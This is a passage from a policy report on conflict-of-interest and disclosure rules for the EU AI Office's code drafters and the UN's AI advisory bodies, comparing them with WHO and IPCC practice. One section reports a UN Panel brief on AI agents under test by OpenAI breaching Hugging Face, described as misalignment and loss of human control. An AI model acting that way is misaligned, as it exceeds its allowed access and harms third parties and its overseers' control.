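Anjinho has since taken up a case about the interests of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's new envoy for industrial AI. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that Snabe would suspend his seats on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027. Four campaign groups still thought he had potential conflicts. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 10 September, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Because the Commission had told the public which boards were involved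 and what Snabe would do about them, critics could judge whether that was enough.

### Stricter rules elsewhere in the EU

The AI Office had stricter rules to draw on, including some in the AI Act itself. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Each must draw up a declaration of interests, which "shall be made publicly available", and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025.

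The same office therefore had to publish the declarations of experts who would advise it on enforcement, but did not have to publish those of the experts who wrote the EU Code. This difference probably reflects how the law came about more than any judgement about risk. Legislators added codes of practice to the AI Act late in the negotiations, and the Act mentions independent experts only as people who may support the drafting. Since the legislators did not foresee that such experts would write the text, they had no reason to regulate their interests. When the AI Office created the role of chair, it could have copied the rule from Article 68.

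The Commission's general 2016 rules for expert groups would also have required more of the chairs. People appointed in a personal capacity to act independently must complete a standard declaration of interests and submit a new one if their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations in an online register while the members serve. The chairs of the EU Code had a similar status and arguably more influence, since most expert groups only advise. But the AI Office recruited them through its own call, which contained no reference to these rules.

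The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU market, publishes its experts' declarations and CVs in a searchable database. It also restricts what experts may do based on the kind of interest they have and how recent it is. A former employee of a manufacturer might be allowed to join general discussions but not to assess that company's drug. This graded approach works well for an agency that handles hundreds of products from different companies. It would have been harder to apply to the EU Code, where almost every clause affects the same few labs, but publishing declarations for thirteen people would have taken little work.

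An explicit look-back period can be severe. In a case about a tobacco contract, the European Ombudsman recorded that the consortium had to confirm that its staff had not worked in the tobacco industry, or on any tobacco-related project, in the previous four calendar years. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude nearly everyone qualified to write the EU Code. A narrower rule, requiring candidates to declare recent work for model providers without automatically barring them, would have given the AI Office the information while excluding far fewer qualified people.

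The Commission already keeps a structured record of how it ruled on each declared or identified conflict among the outside experts who assess applications to the European Defence Fund. Anjinho (2025) thanked it for these efforts in a letter dated 10 July, the day the EU Code came out. The Commission had agreed to ask those experts to explain potential conflicts, and to log the ones that led it to exclude people at an early stage. A similar record for the EU Code would let an auditor check whether the AI Office had applied its "no interest" test to all candidates in the same way, even if the forms stayed confidential.

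The AI Office had another chance to tighten the terms when it began a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. It announced that it would draw up this code in essentially the same way as the first, again with independent experts as chairs. If it also reused the 2024 terms, the chairs had to pass the same strict test, with no look-back period and no duty to report new interests, and the office could again choose whether to publish their declarations.

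## The United Nations writes a duty to disclose and appoints its AI panel, 2023 to March 2026

The AI Office chose no lab employees to write the EU Code, and the Safety Report lists none among its writers. The United Nations, however, has appointed lab employees to both of its AI bodies. In August 2025, governments made disclosure compulsory for the second body, the UN Panel, but did not decide who would read the disclosures or what would happen as a result.

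### Executives on the Advisory Body

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the UN Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in their personal capacity. The UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, was open to experts from industry and said nominees would be judged on their "suitability, capacity and willingness" to contribute. The UN did not list independence as a separate criterion, although suitability could have covered it.

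The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, as one of the two co-chairs. The other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Another member, Nazneen Rajani, ran Collinear AI, a start-up that helps companies adopt openly available language models.

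In its interim report of December 2023, the body proposed seven functions for international governance, the seventh of which was "compliance and accountability based on norms". Such a system could impose costs on Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which employed the three executives. But the body could only recommend it, and the executives were a small minority of the members.

Members who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from their employers, but their employers still pay them. Murati's advice could affect OpenAI's costs whether she gave it as an executive or as a private expert. At WHO, serving in a personal capacity triggers the duty to declare interests.

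The UN published the terms of reference for its High-Level Advisory Body on AI as an annex to the interim version of the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and put a biography of each member online. The members' page has no declarations of interests, although the UN may have collected some privately.

The biographies are an uneven substitute for declarations. Jaan Tallinn's mentions his angel investing, his donations and a former role as an investor director of DeepMind, but leaves out Anthropic, whose first large funding round he had led two years earlier. The biography of Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, says she does "extensive consultancy in the private sector" but names no clients. The UN and the AI Office evidently had no common idea of what a biography should contain. Marietje Schaake's UN biography lists four nonprofits that she advised, but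 the one the AI Office published a year later, when she became a chair of the EU Code, named none.

### How the duty changed between March and August 2025

The duty to disclose is in paragraph 2 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published a first draft on 19 March 2025. The table shows how the wording changed.

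| Version | Force | What candidates disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | Mandatory | Financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence | At nomination |
| Second revision, 4 June | Encouraged | All actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest | At nomination and, if appointed, on an ongoing basis |
| Third revision, 24 June | Mandatory | All conflicts of interest | At nomination and, if appointed, on an ongoing basis |
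| Adopted text, 26 August | Mandatory | All conflicts of interest | At nomination and, if appointed, on an ongoing basis |

The first draft would have created two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to assist them. Candidates for both committees would have had to disclose their interests, but a member who took a job at an AI lab after being appointed would not have had to report it. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, welcomed the duty to disclose in its comments on the draft (ICC, 2025).

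In May the negotiators proposed another structure, in which an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would select the Panel's 40 members. Governments would choose half of the committee and the Secretary-General the other half (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The committee could also have examined the candidates' interests, because it would have been separate from the UN offices that support the Panel. Less than three weeks later, the second revision dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend a list of 40 names to the General Assembly instead (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025).

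The second revision by the UN General Assembly's negotiators also had the broadest disclosure clause of any version in the table. It covered perceived conflicts as well as actual and potential ones, and it asked members to keep their disclosures up to date. But it only "encourages" candidates to comply, so a candidate could have omitted a relevant shareholding without breaking a rule.

Twenty days later, the third UN General Assembly revision replaced "encourages" with "requires" and dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". This looks like a bargain in which some governments accepted a binding duty in exchange for vaguer wording, though the drafts contain no explanation. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, did not change the clause, and the adopted text changed its wording only slightly.

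The adopted wording made disclosure compulsory but left its scope less certain. "All conflicts of interest" can include perceived ones, and a cautious candidate would read it that way. But suppose a researcher's salary comes from a foundation whose main donor owns shares in a lab, and she is sure that this has never influenced her work. Under the June wording, she would have listed it as a perceived conflict if she chose to take part, but under the adopted wording she must list it if it is a conflict, and she may honestly conclude that it is not.

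The March draft required candidates to disclose "interests", while the adopted text requires them to disclose "conflicts of interest, which could include" such interests. On WHO's form, the expert lists interests and the staff decide which of them amount to a conflict. A candidate for the UN Panel has to make part of that judgement before anyone else has seen the facts. The adopted text reduces this problem by referring to interests that "may" affect impartiality, so candidates do not have to be certain that theirs will.

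The continuing duty to disclose improves on the EU Code, whose chairs declared their interests once, when they applied. A Panel member who accepts a consultancy in the second year of a three-year term has to disclose it.

### What the resolution leaves open

Paragraph 2 does not name anyone to receive or examine the disclosures. It sets no look-back period or minimum amount and does not provide for recusal. A member who concealed an interest would break the rule, but the resolution has no procedure for removing that member before their term ends.

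The resolution also does not require the UN to publish what members disclose. In paragraph 11, however, the same governments invited voluntary contributions to the Panel that donors make public "in the interest of full transparency". The public should therefore learn which foundations support the Panel, but the resolution gives it no right to know whether a foundation pays one of the members, or which one.

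The clause requires candidates to include their disclosures in their nominations, which went to the Secretary-General. It is less clear whether the governments that voted on the appointments were supposed to see the disclosures.

Paragraph 3 also bars more than two members from sharing a nationality or an affiliation, so Google could not have had three employees on the Panel. The rule does not extend to shared funders. Five professors at five universities could all depend on grants from one foundation and still satisfy the affiliation limit.

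Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026 that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". They disagreed mainly about their own role. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Panel's independence from large technology companies had wide support.

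Agreement on that aim did not produce rules for achieving it. At the IPCC, governments meeting in plenary adopted the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN Panel has no plenary, so Oweke concludes that its co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the rules of procedure and also administer them. If these include rules on conflicts of interest, the Panel's leaders will decide what they themselves must declare and when they must step aside. They could write strict rules or appoint outsiders to apply them, but the resolution does not require either.

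### Whether to exclude people who work for companies

In April 2025, while governments were discussing the first draft, three researchers linked to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed excluding people with industry ties from the committee in charge. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that the main report would have scientific credibility only if the experts drafting it were independent of both companies and governments. They wanted the UN to reject applicants with "ongoing direct or significant indirect ties" to either.

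A footnote defines those ties as a current job with a government or a private company, or significant pay from consulting for one. Former employees could still apply, so the rule would have admitted a retired executive with millions of dollars in a lab's shares, unless the UN separately asked about shareholdings. It also would not have covered researchers at nonprofits supported by a lab's investors. Co-author Robert Trager, for example, lists an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received grants from Coefficient Giving.

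Morse and colleagues accepted that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and did not want to lose it. They proposed an advisory council of large and small AI companies, which would meet the expert committee at least three times a year and comment on its drafts. They expected regular meetings to encourage industry to share more information. If the council was unanimous, it could add a footnote to the report. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could also include up to three experts with industry ties.

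ICC argued for full membership. It said that private companies produce many of the breakthroughs in AI and have much of the expertise, so the Panel needed scientists involved in that work to reflect "real-world AI developments". As a business organisation, ICC had an obvious reason to want companies represented. Its argument is still serious, because academics often cannot examine the most capable models from the inside. But it does not explain why company scientists must help decide the text when they could give evidence to the people who do.

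Governments did not adopt the Oxford model. They merged the two proposed committees into a single panel, which left no separate drafting committee to exclude anyone from. The resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, but it does not limit company employees to that role. The only employer whose staff it excludes is the UN itself. This fits Oweke's account, in which governments were also wary of UN agencies that compete for mandates and money.

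### From 2,600 applicants to 40 names

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates had to complete an online form and send a CV of no more than three pages. The UN's public notice, *Open Call for Candidates*, lists the selection criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. It does not mention conflicts of interest, although the resolution required candidates to disclose them in the nomination, and the form would be the most natural place for this.

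Panel members are unpaid, as were the chairs of the EU Code. A lab that gives an employee work time to serve on the Panel is in effect paying for part of the Panel's work.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the applications. Guterres, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, called this an independent review. It was presumably independent of companies, but the same three UN bodies also staff the Panel's secretariat, so they went on to work for the members they had helped to choose.

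The reviewers had 96 days between the deadline and 4 February 2026, when Guterres sent his list to the General Assembly. The resolution required every candidate to disclose, and nobody could have examined 2,600 disclosures closely in that time. The reviewers could have managed to check those of a hundred finalists, and may have done so.

At the press conference that day, Guterres described the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Several of them had jobs at technology companies, so the description can only refer to how they were to work on the panel.

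A UN official also told reporters that the Panel would exchange information with private research labs and that safeguards would deal with conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal's *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026). The article is a machine-written summary of the briefing and a weak source, but the promise is consistent with the UN's other statements. In its FAQ, the UN says the Panel is independent because members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose interests that could create a conflict.

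The call, the FAQ and the Secretary-General's statements do not state who assessed the disclosures, what test they applied, or whether any candidate agreed before nomination to stay out of certain subjects. The UN may have made such arrangements without announcing them. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that by July 2026 the UN had published no declarations of individual members' interests. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The European Commission, by comparison, offers a file with the biographies and declarations of interest of everyone on its own scientific panel for AI.

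### The members with company posts

In the United Nations list of Panel members, eight people have a current post at a company.

| Member | Country | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta | Research director |
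| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Ghamut | Founding partner |

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, which matches the first four rows. They work for different companies, so the limit of two per affiliation did not affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no employees on the Panel.

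Some of these posts create stronger interests than others. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) describes Tadesse as a principal research scientist in a Microsoft lab that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. Microsoft would gain or lose little from what the Panel writes about crop monitoring. Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI, and the Panel's findings on these subjects could influence how governments regulate Meta. Barral is a senior director at a company that builds frontier models and sells medical applications of AI, so she may have an interest in the chapters on both risks and benefits.

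The Panel can set up working groups, so it could fairly easily keep members away from the subjects closest to their employers. Nickel could write about AI and languages, for example, while others assessed the rules for frontier models. This would work less well for the annual report as a whole, because all 40 members are responsible for it.

Most of the UN's entries on panel members run to only about thirty words, too few to cover grants and consultancies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, but his entry does not indicate whether he still has shares in Alibaba. Vukosi Marivate co-founded the company Lelapa AI and holds a chair at the University of Pretoria whose title includes the name of the bank Absa. Most professors' titles do not include their sponsors, so funding ties like this are usually harder to see. The members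 may have disclosed all of these interests privately.

### The vote of 12 February

The General Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", a phrase that could cover how the UN had selected its members, but her arguments concerned the UN's mandate. *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes her as telling the meeting that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both come from universities.

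Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that this person had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about "a potential conflict of interest". The only Russian on the list is Neznamov, and the bank is Sberbank. His entry describes him as managing director of one area of the bank's AI work, not as its head. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

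Ukraine was at war with Russia and had reason to oppose any Russian nominee, but its concern would be reasonable even from a neutral country, because Neznamov works for a government-controlled company with an interest in AI. By the same reasoning, employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta also have potential conflicts, and UNRIC's summary of the meeting records no government objecting to them. The Ukrainian representative said he was relying on "available information", which suggests he had not seen Neznamov's disclosure.

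Governments voted on the 40 names together, so even a well-founded objection to one person had little chance of success. Ukraine could vote for all 40, including Neznamov, vote against all 40, or abstain. WHO's notice period, by contrast, lets the public comment on each proposed expert before the appointment becomes final. The UN published its list eight days before the vote, and the resolution did not provide for comments on individuals.

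The United Kingdom voted for the list and urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. UNRIC's summary of the British speech does not mention conflict-of-interest rules.

### The first meeting

The members met online on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but sets no stricter standard of independence for them than for other members. WHO tells its staff to look for chairs without a conflict, and the IPCC can make an exception for authors with a conflict but not for its leaders. Bengio's entry on the UN's list identifies him as co-president of the nonprofit LawZero but does not name its donors.

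In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", but he did not describe the safeguards. Neither governments nor the UN would approve the Panel's findings, so no one outside the Panel could correct a passage influenced by a member's interests. The members had four months to agree on working methods and produce a first report for the UN's AI governance meeting in Geneva in July.

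## The dispute over the UN Panel's independence, July to December 2026

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva. Maria Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. A week later, five researchers in Sweden argued that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. In September a newspaper investigation linked the Panel to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

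### Donors and members in the preliminary report

The secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, for "financial and in-kind contributions" on the last page of the report. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not give amounts, separate money from in-kind help, or mention any conditions. Spain's contribution may have included the members' three-day meeting in Madrid in April, which would count as in-kind help.

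The Panel needs donors partly because the UN is short of money. António Guterres complained at the launch that governments do not always pay their UN dues in full and on time. Two weeks earlier, Yoshua Bengio had asked the General Assembly to keep funding in-person meetings, which he called vital (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

In resolution 79/325, governments invited voluntary contributions that donors make public. Naming the donors satisfies this clause on a narrow reading. But governments gave "full transparency" as the clause's purpose, and since a contribution is a sum of money or a service, that would seem to require disclosing at least its size. Donors could still publish the figures themselves, in a grant list or a national budget.

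The report covers the members' independence on the page before it names the donors. The members are "experts on mission", a legal status for outsiders who carry out tasks for the UN, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations on experts' conduct also apply to them. The page does not mention the members' duty to disclose their interests, and the report contains no declarations. A promise to refuse instructions helps if a minister or an employer tries to dictate a passage, but it does not address shares or a grant, which can affect a member's judgement without anyone giving an instruction.

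The report opens with a list of the Panel's 40 members by name and country, but not employer. The UN's website gives the employers, but a reader who has only the report cannot tell that Maximilian Nickel works for Meta, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind or Andrei Neznamov for the Russian bank Sberbank.

The text mentions products of all three companies. The executive summary credits AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, with predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A box on open-source AI mentions Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. A passage on existing forums for governments, scientists and developers includes the AI Journey Conference, which Sberbank organises. These examples are defensible. AlphaFold would appear in almost any survey of AI in science, and GigaChat appears alongside a model from its Russian rival Yandex in a list that covers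 several regions. Printing the members' employers would have let readers notice the overlap and decide for themselves that it was harmless.

### The critique from Umeå

On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel needed to show it was independent of industry and governments, and had not shown its independence from either. Without independence, they said, the Panel would be hard to distinguish from the interest groups already competing for influence over AI policy.

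The critics based their argument about industry on what the report leaves out. It names donors but not amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations by members. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but complained that the Panel was asking the public to trust its members as scientists, when climate scientists had had to earn that trust by being open.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the report's evidence. They wanted the Panel to explain how it corrects for its heavy reliance on figures from AI developers, and organisations close to them, when it describes what AI can do. The Panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The problem would remain even if no Panel member had a financial interest, because outsiders often have no other source for such figures.

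Critics also objected that the report gives more space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt these members' integrity. Under the IPCC's distinction, this is a matter of balancing views. But readers cannot judge the balance because the report does not explain how the Panel ranked its topics.

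The critics' case about government influence is weaker. They wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. The UN had already stated in its FAQ that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. The critics had better reason to ask who sets the agenda. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel as a whole had chosen the themes of its seven working groups, but the Panel also wrote in its report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

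The article ends with five proposals. The table compares them with what the Panel had in place when the report came out.

| Proposal | In place by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements | A short account of the process, and the co-chairs' briefing to governments |
| Publish meeting summaries, submitted evidence and replies to expert feedback | The number of meetings: one in person and more than 60 online |
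| Show where members disagree, and how strong the evidence is for each position | A general disclaimer and a list of gaps in the evidence |
| Publish members' declarations and the amounts and conditions of donations; create a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules | The donors' names, and a duty on members to disclose interests |
| Pool or ring-fence donations, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat | Three drafting staff who answer to the Panel on content |

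On the third proposal, the disclaimer states that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". This allows for dissent but does not reveal what anyone dissented from, so readers cannot tell whether the members employed by labs opposed a finding about labs.

The Panel had made some progress towards the fifth. Its three drafting staff belong to the United Nations University and report to the Panel on substance. But the secretariat also includes nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and raises the money, although according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office and had wanted to draw on several UN bodies.

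The critics assigned the first three proposals to the Panel and the last two to governments and the UN Secretariat. This division makes sense for the declarations, because candidates sent their disclosures to the Secretary-General with their nominations and the Panel may not hold them. But the members could publish their own interests without asking anyone, and the Panel could agree on recusal rules at one of its weekly meetings.

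The article discloses that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN Advisory Body, which recommended creating the Panel, and that grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support the lab's work. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it had received funding from Omidyar Network, which has also funded the body that the article criticises. The disclosure gives no amounts either, although commentators have less reason to give them than the drafters of a UN report.

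### Whether naming donors is enough

The Panel's members are unpaid, and donations pay for meetings and support. A donor could still influence the work by offering money for a brief on a subject it cares about, or by declining to give again after a report it disliked. The critics are right that publishing the donor's name doesn't prevent either.

Naming donors lets outsiders check the text for signs of favour. Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The company went public in November 2026, and the shares, if Omidyar Network has kept them, have since been worth far more than it paid. It is unclear from the announcement whether the shares belong to the Omidyar Network Fund or to another part of the organisation. A reader who knows about them can check how the Panel treats companies like Anthropic. The Panel is critical, warning that power over AI is concentrated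 in a few firms and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions.

This check works only if the reader knows about the shares, which the Panel does not mention. It also covers only what the Panel wrote, not what it left out or postponed. The Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other subjects. If a donor had earmarked money for one of these briefs, that could explain why it came out before the others, but readers could not learn of the earmark from a list of names.

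The amounts matter for similar reasons. A foundation that paid for half the secretariat would have a lot of power over the Panel, even if it never used that power, while one that paid for a few flights would have little. The same applies to the three donor governments. Spain had also co-led the negotiations on the resolution with Costa Rica. Four of the Panel's 40 members come from the donor countries, which is unremarkable for economies of that size.

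The pooled fund the critics propose would make it harder to connect a donor with a particular output, but the Panel would still depend on its largest donor, who could threaten to leave. Publishing the amounts and conditions of donations is easier and would let outsiders judge how serious the dependence is.

### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It examines the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Because the brief was mainly about a company's conduct, Panel members' interests were more relevant than they would be in a general survey.

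The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), has no statement of interests and names no donors. It quotes two members. It describes Qinghua Lu as an expert in AI engineering and safety but does not name an employer. It identifies Bengio as co-chair and winner of the Turing Award but omits his post as co-president of LawZero, which is in the UN's list of members.

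The omission matters because Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". A public loss of confidence in current training methods could help LawZero raise money for its alternative. Bengio held this opinion long before he founded LawZero, but a journalist who quoted him from the release would have been better informed if it had mentioned his other job.

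The Panel issued the findings in its own name, and other members also had interests in the subject. OpenAI has no employee on the Panel, but the members include employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, and of Microsoft, which owns a large part of it. Employees of the competitors might have reason to be hard on OpenAI, while a Microsoft employee might have reason to be lenient.

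In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected that the Panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure to align the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight (*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, 2026). They argued that this framing draws attention away from the company's liability. They also listed the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of their four main concerns, three months after they and their colleagues had first asked for declarations.

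### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, four days after the brief, the British newspaper Byline Times published its investigation. Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. In the headline, Ahmed named OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That one quoted word doesn't make clear whether the UN was referring to actual conflicts, potential conflicts that members had declared, or conflicts it had already dealt with. Acknowledging a conflict also wouldn't mean accepting that a donor had changed anything in the Panel's texts.

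Public records show ties of the general kind that Ahmed described. The most direct is between the Panel and Omidyar Network, which has announced a purchase of Anthropic shares and whose Fund is one of the four named donors. A less direct tie involves Bengio, one of the Panel's 40 members, who leads LawZero. Two of LawZero's first donors, Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, have links to Anthropic shares, but this money supports LawZero, not the Panel.

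The links to OpenAI are looser. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. A grant gives the donor no shares, so a donor that "financed" OpenAI does not necessarily gain from its success. An investor in Anthropic may even gain when OpenAI does badly.

Ressa has an older connection to Omidyar Network, which invested in Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded, in 2015. It gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018, after the country's securities regulator had ruled the arrangement an illegal form of foreign control. The investment ended years before the Panel was formed, and a public declaration could explain it in a sentence.

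None of these records contains a request from a donor about the Panel's work. They show who paid whom and, in some cases, who owned shares, but not whether the UN knew about the ties or acted because of them.

The co-chairs had talked about this kind of pressure before the article appeared. In June, according to UN Transcripts, Ressa told the General Assembly that appointing 40 experts had not freed them from the pull of governments or of "a heavily industry-funded field". She said the members had felt this pull and resisted it. Bengio described the Panel as independent of any company, government or institution, including the UN. Ressa's statement is more useful because she admitted that the pressure exists, but neither co-chair described a procedure for dealing with it.

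### Working methods and the missing rules

Bengio described how the Panel divided the work. Members ranked the seven working groups and chose the ones where they thought their expertise would help most. All members could read every group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow its decisions. A smaller editorial group of volunteers handled urgent questions, and its meetings were also open to all members.

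This openness offers some protection, because 39 colleagues can notice if a member tries to soften a passage about an employer. But a member could also comment on any chapter, including one that affected the company paying their salary, which is close to the opposite of recusal. In his opening statement, Bengio mentioned expertise and preference as grounds for joining a group, but not interests. The Panel may have made private arrangements for particular members.

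The next steps listed in the preliminary report are to produce further thematic briefs and to take account of governments' discussions in Geneva. They do not include rules of procedure. Bengio told governments that the Panel would refine its processes and might add a way to consult outside experts. By early December 2026, the Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure or members' declarations, or to have announced a conflict-of-interest committee. It could have adopted rules without making them public.

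The Panel's next annual report is due for the second meeting of governments, in New York in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*. The members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so any rules they adopt before then would cover most of their work.

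## The same ties tested under each body's rules

The table shows what each body's published rules require. "Not stated" means those rules do not cover the point, though officials may have settled it in private.

| | WHO | IPCC | Safety Report | EU Code | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Anyone who advises in a personal capacity, including peer reviewers | Leaders, lead authors, review editors, professional staff | "Those contributing to outputs", with no form | Candidates for chair and vice-chair | Candidates and members |
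| Look-back period | 4 years for jobs, consulting and grants; current shares only | None; current interests only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Employer's funding | Support for the expert's research unit; employer's interests if the expert knows of them | Relevant interests of employers and funders | Not stated | "Indirect" interests, undefined | Not stated |
| Reviewer | The unit that runs the work; ethics office in doubtful cases | Working group's bureau or Conflict of Interest Committee | Not stated | The AI Office, which also made the appointments | Not stated |
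| Recusal | Yes, from part or all of the work | Yes, or sale of the interest | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | Summary of interests with the final text | Only when a conflicted author stays on | Reports should be open about interests | Optional | Not stated |
| Updating | Promptly | Promptly, and once a year | Not stated | Not stated | Ongoing |

The examples below apply each body's rules to four invented people. WHO and the IPCC do not write AI texts, so their present rules are applied as if they did. For the EU Code, each person applies to be a chair or vice-chair, because the AI Office asked nobody else for a declaration.

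### A salary that depends on one foundation

Ruth owns no shares and earns $120,000 a year at a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. One foundation, whose main donor owns shares in a lab, provides 60 per cent of the nonprofit's budget. If the nonprofit spreads that money evenly over its costs, $72,000 of Ruth's salary comes from the foundation.

At WHO she would declare the job, because the form covers pay from nonprofits with an interest in the subject as well as from companies. The form also has an obvious place for the grant, since WHO asks whether each interest belongs to the expert, a relative, the employer or the research unit. She would have to mention the donor's shares only if she knew about them and thought they might seem to influence her. The unit in charge of the text would then assess what she declared. WHO tells its staff to consider whether an interest is personal or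 institutional, and what position the expert holds in the institution. A junior researcher would probably take part in everything, and WHO would publish a line about her employer's funding. The nonprofit's director, who negotiates the grant, might have to leave before the group decided on its recommendations.

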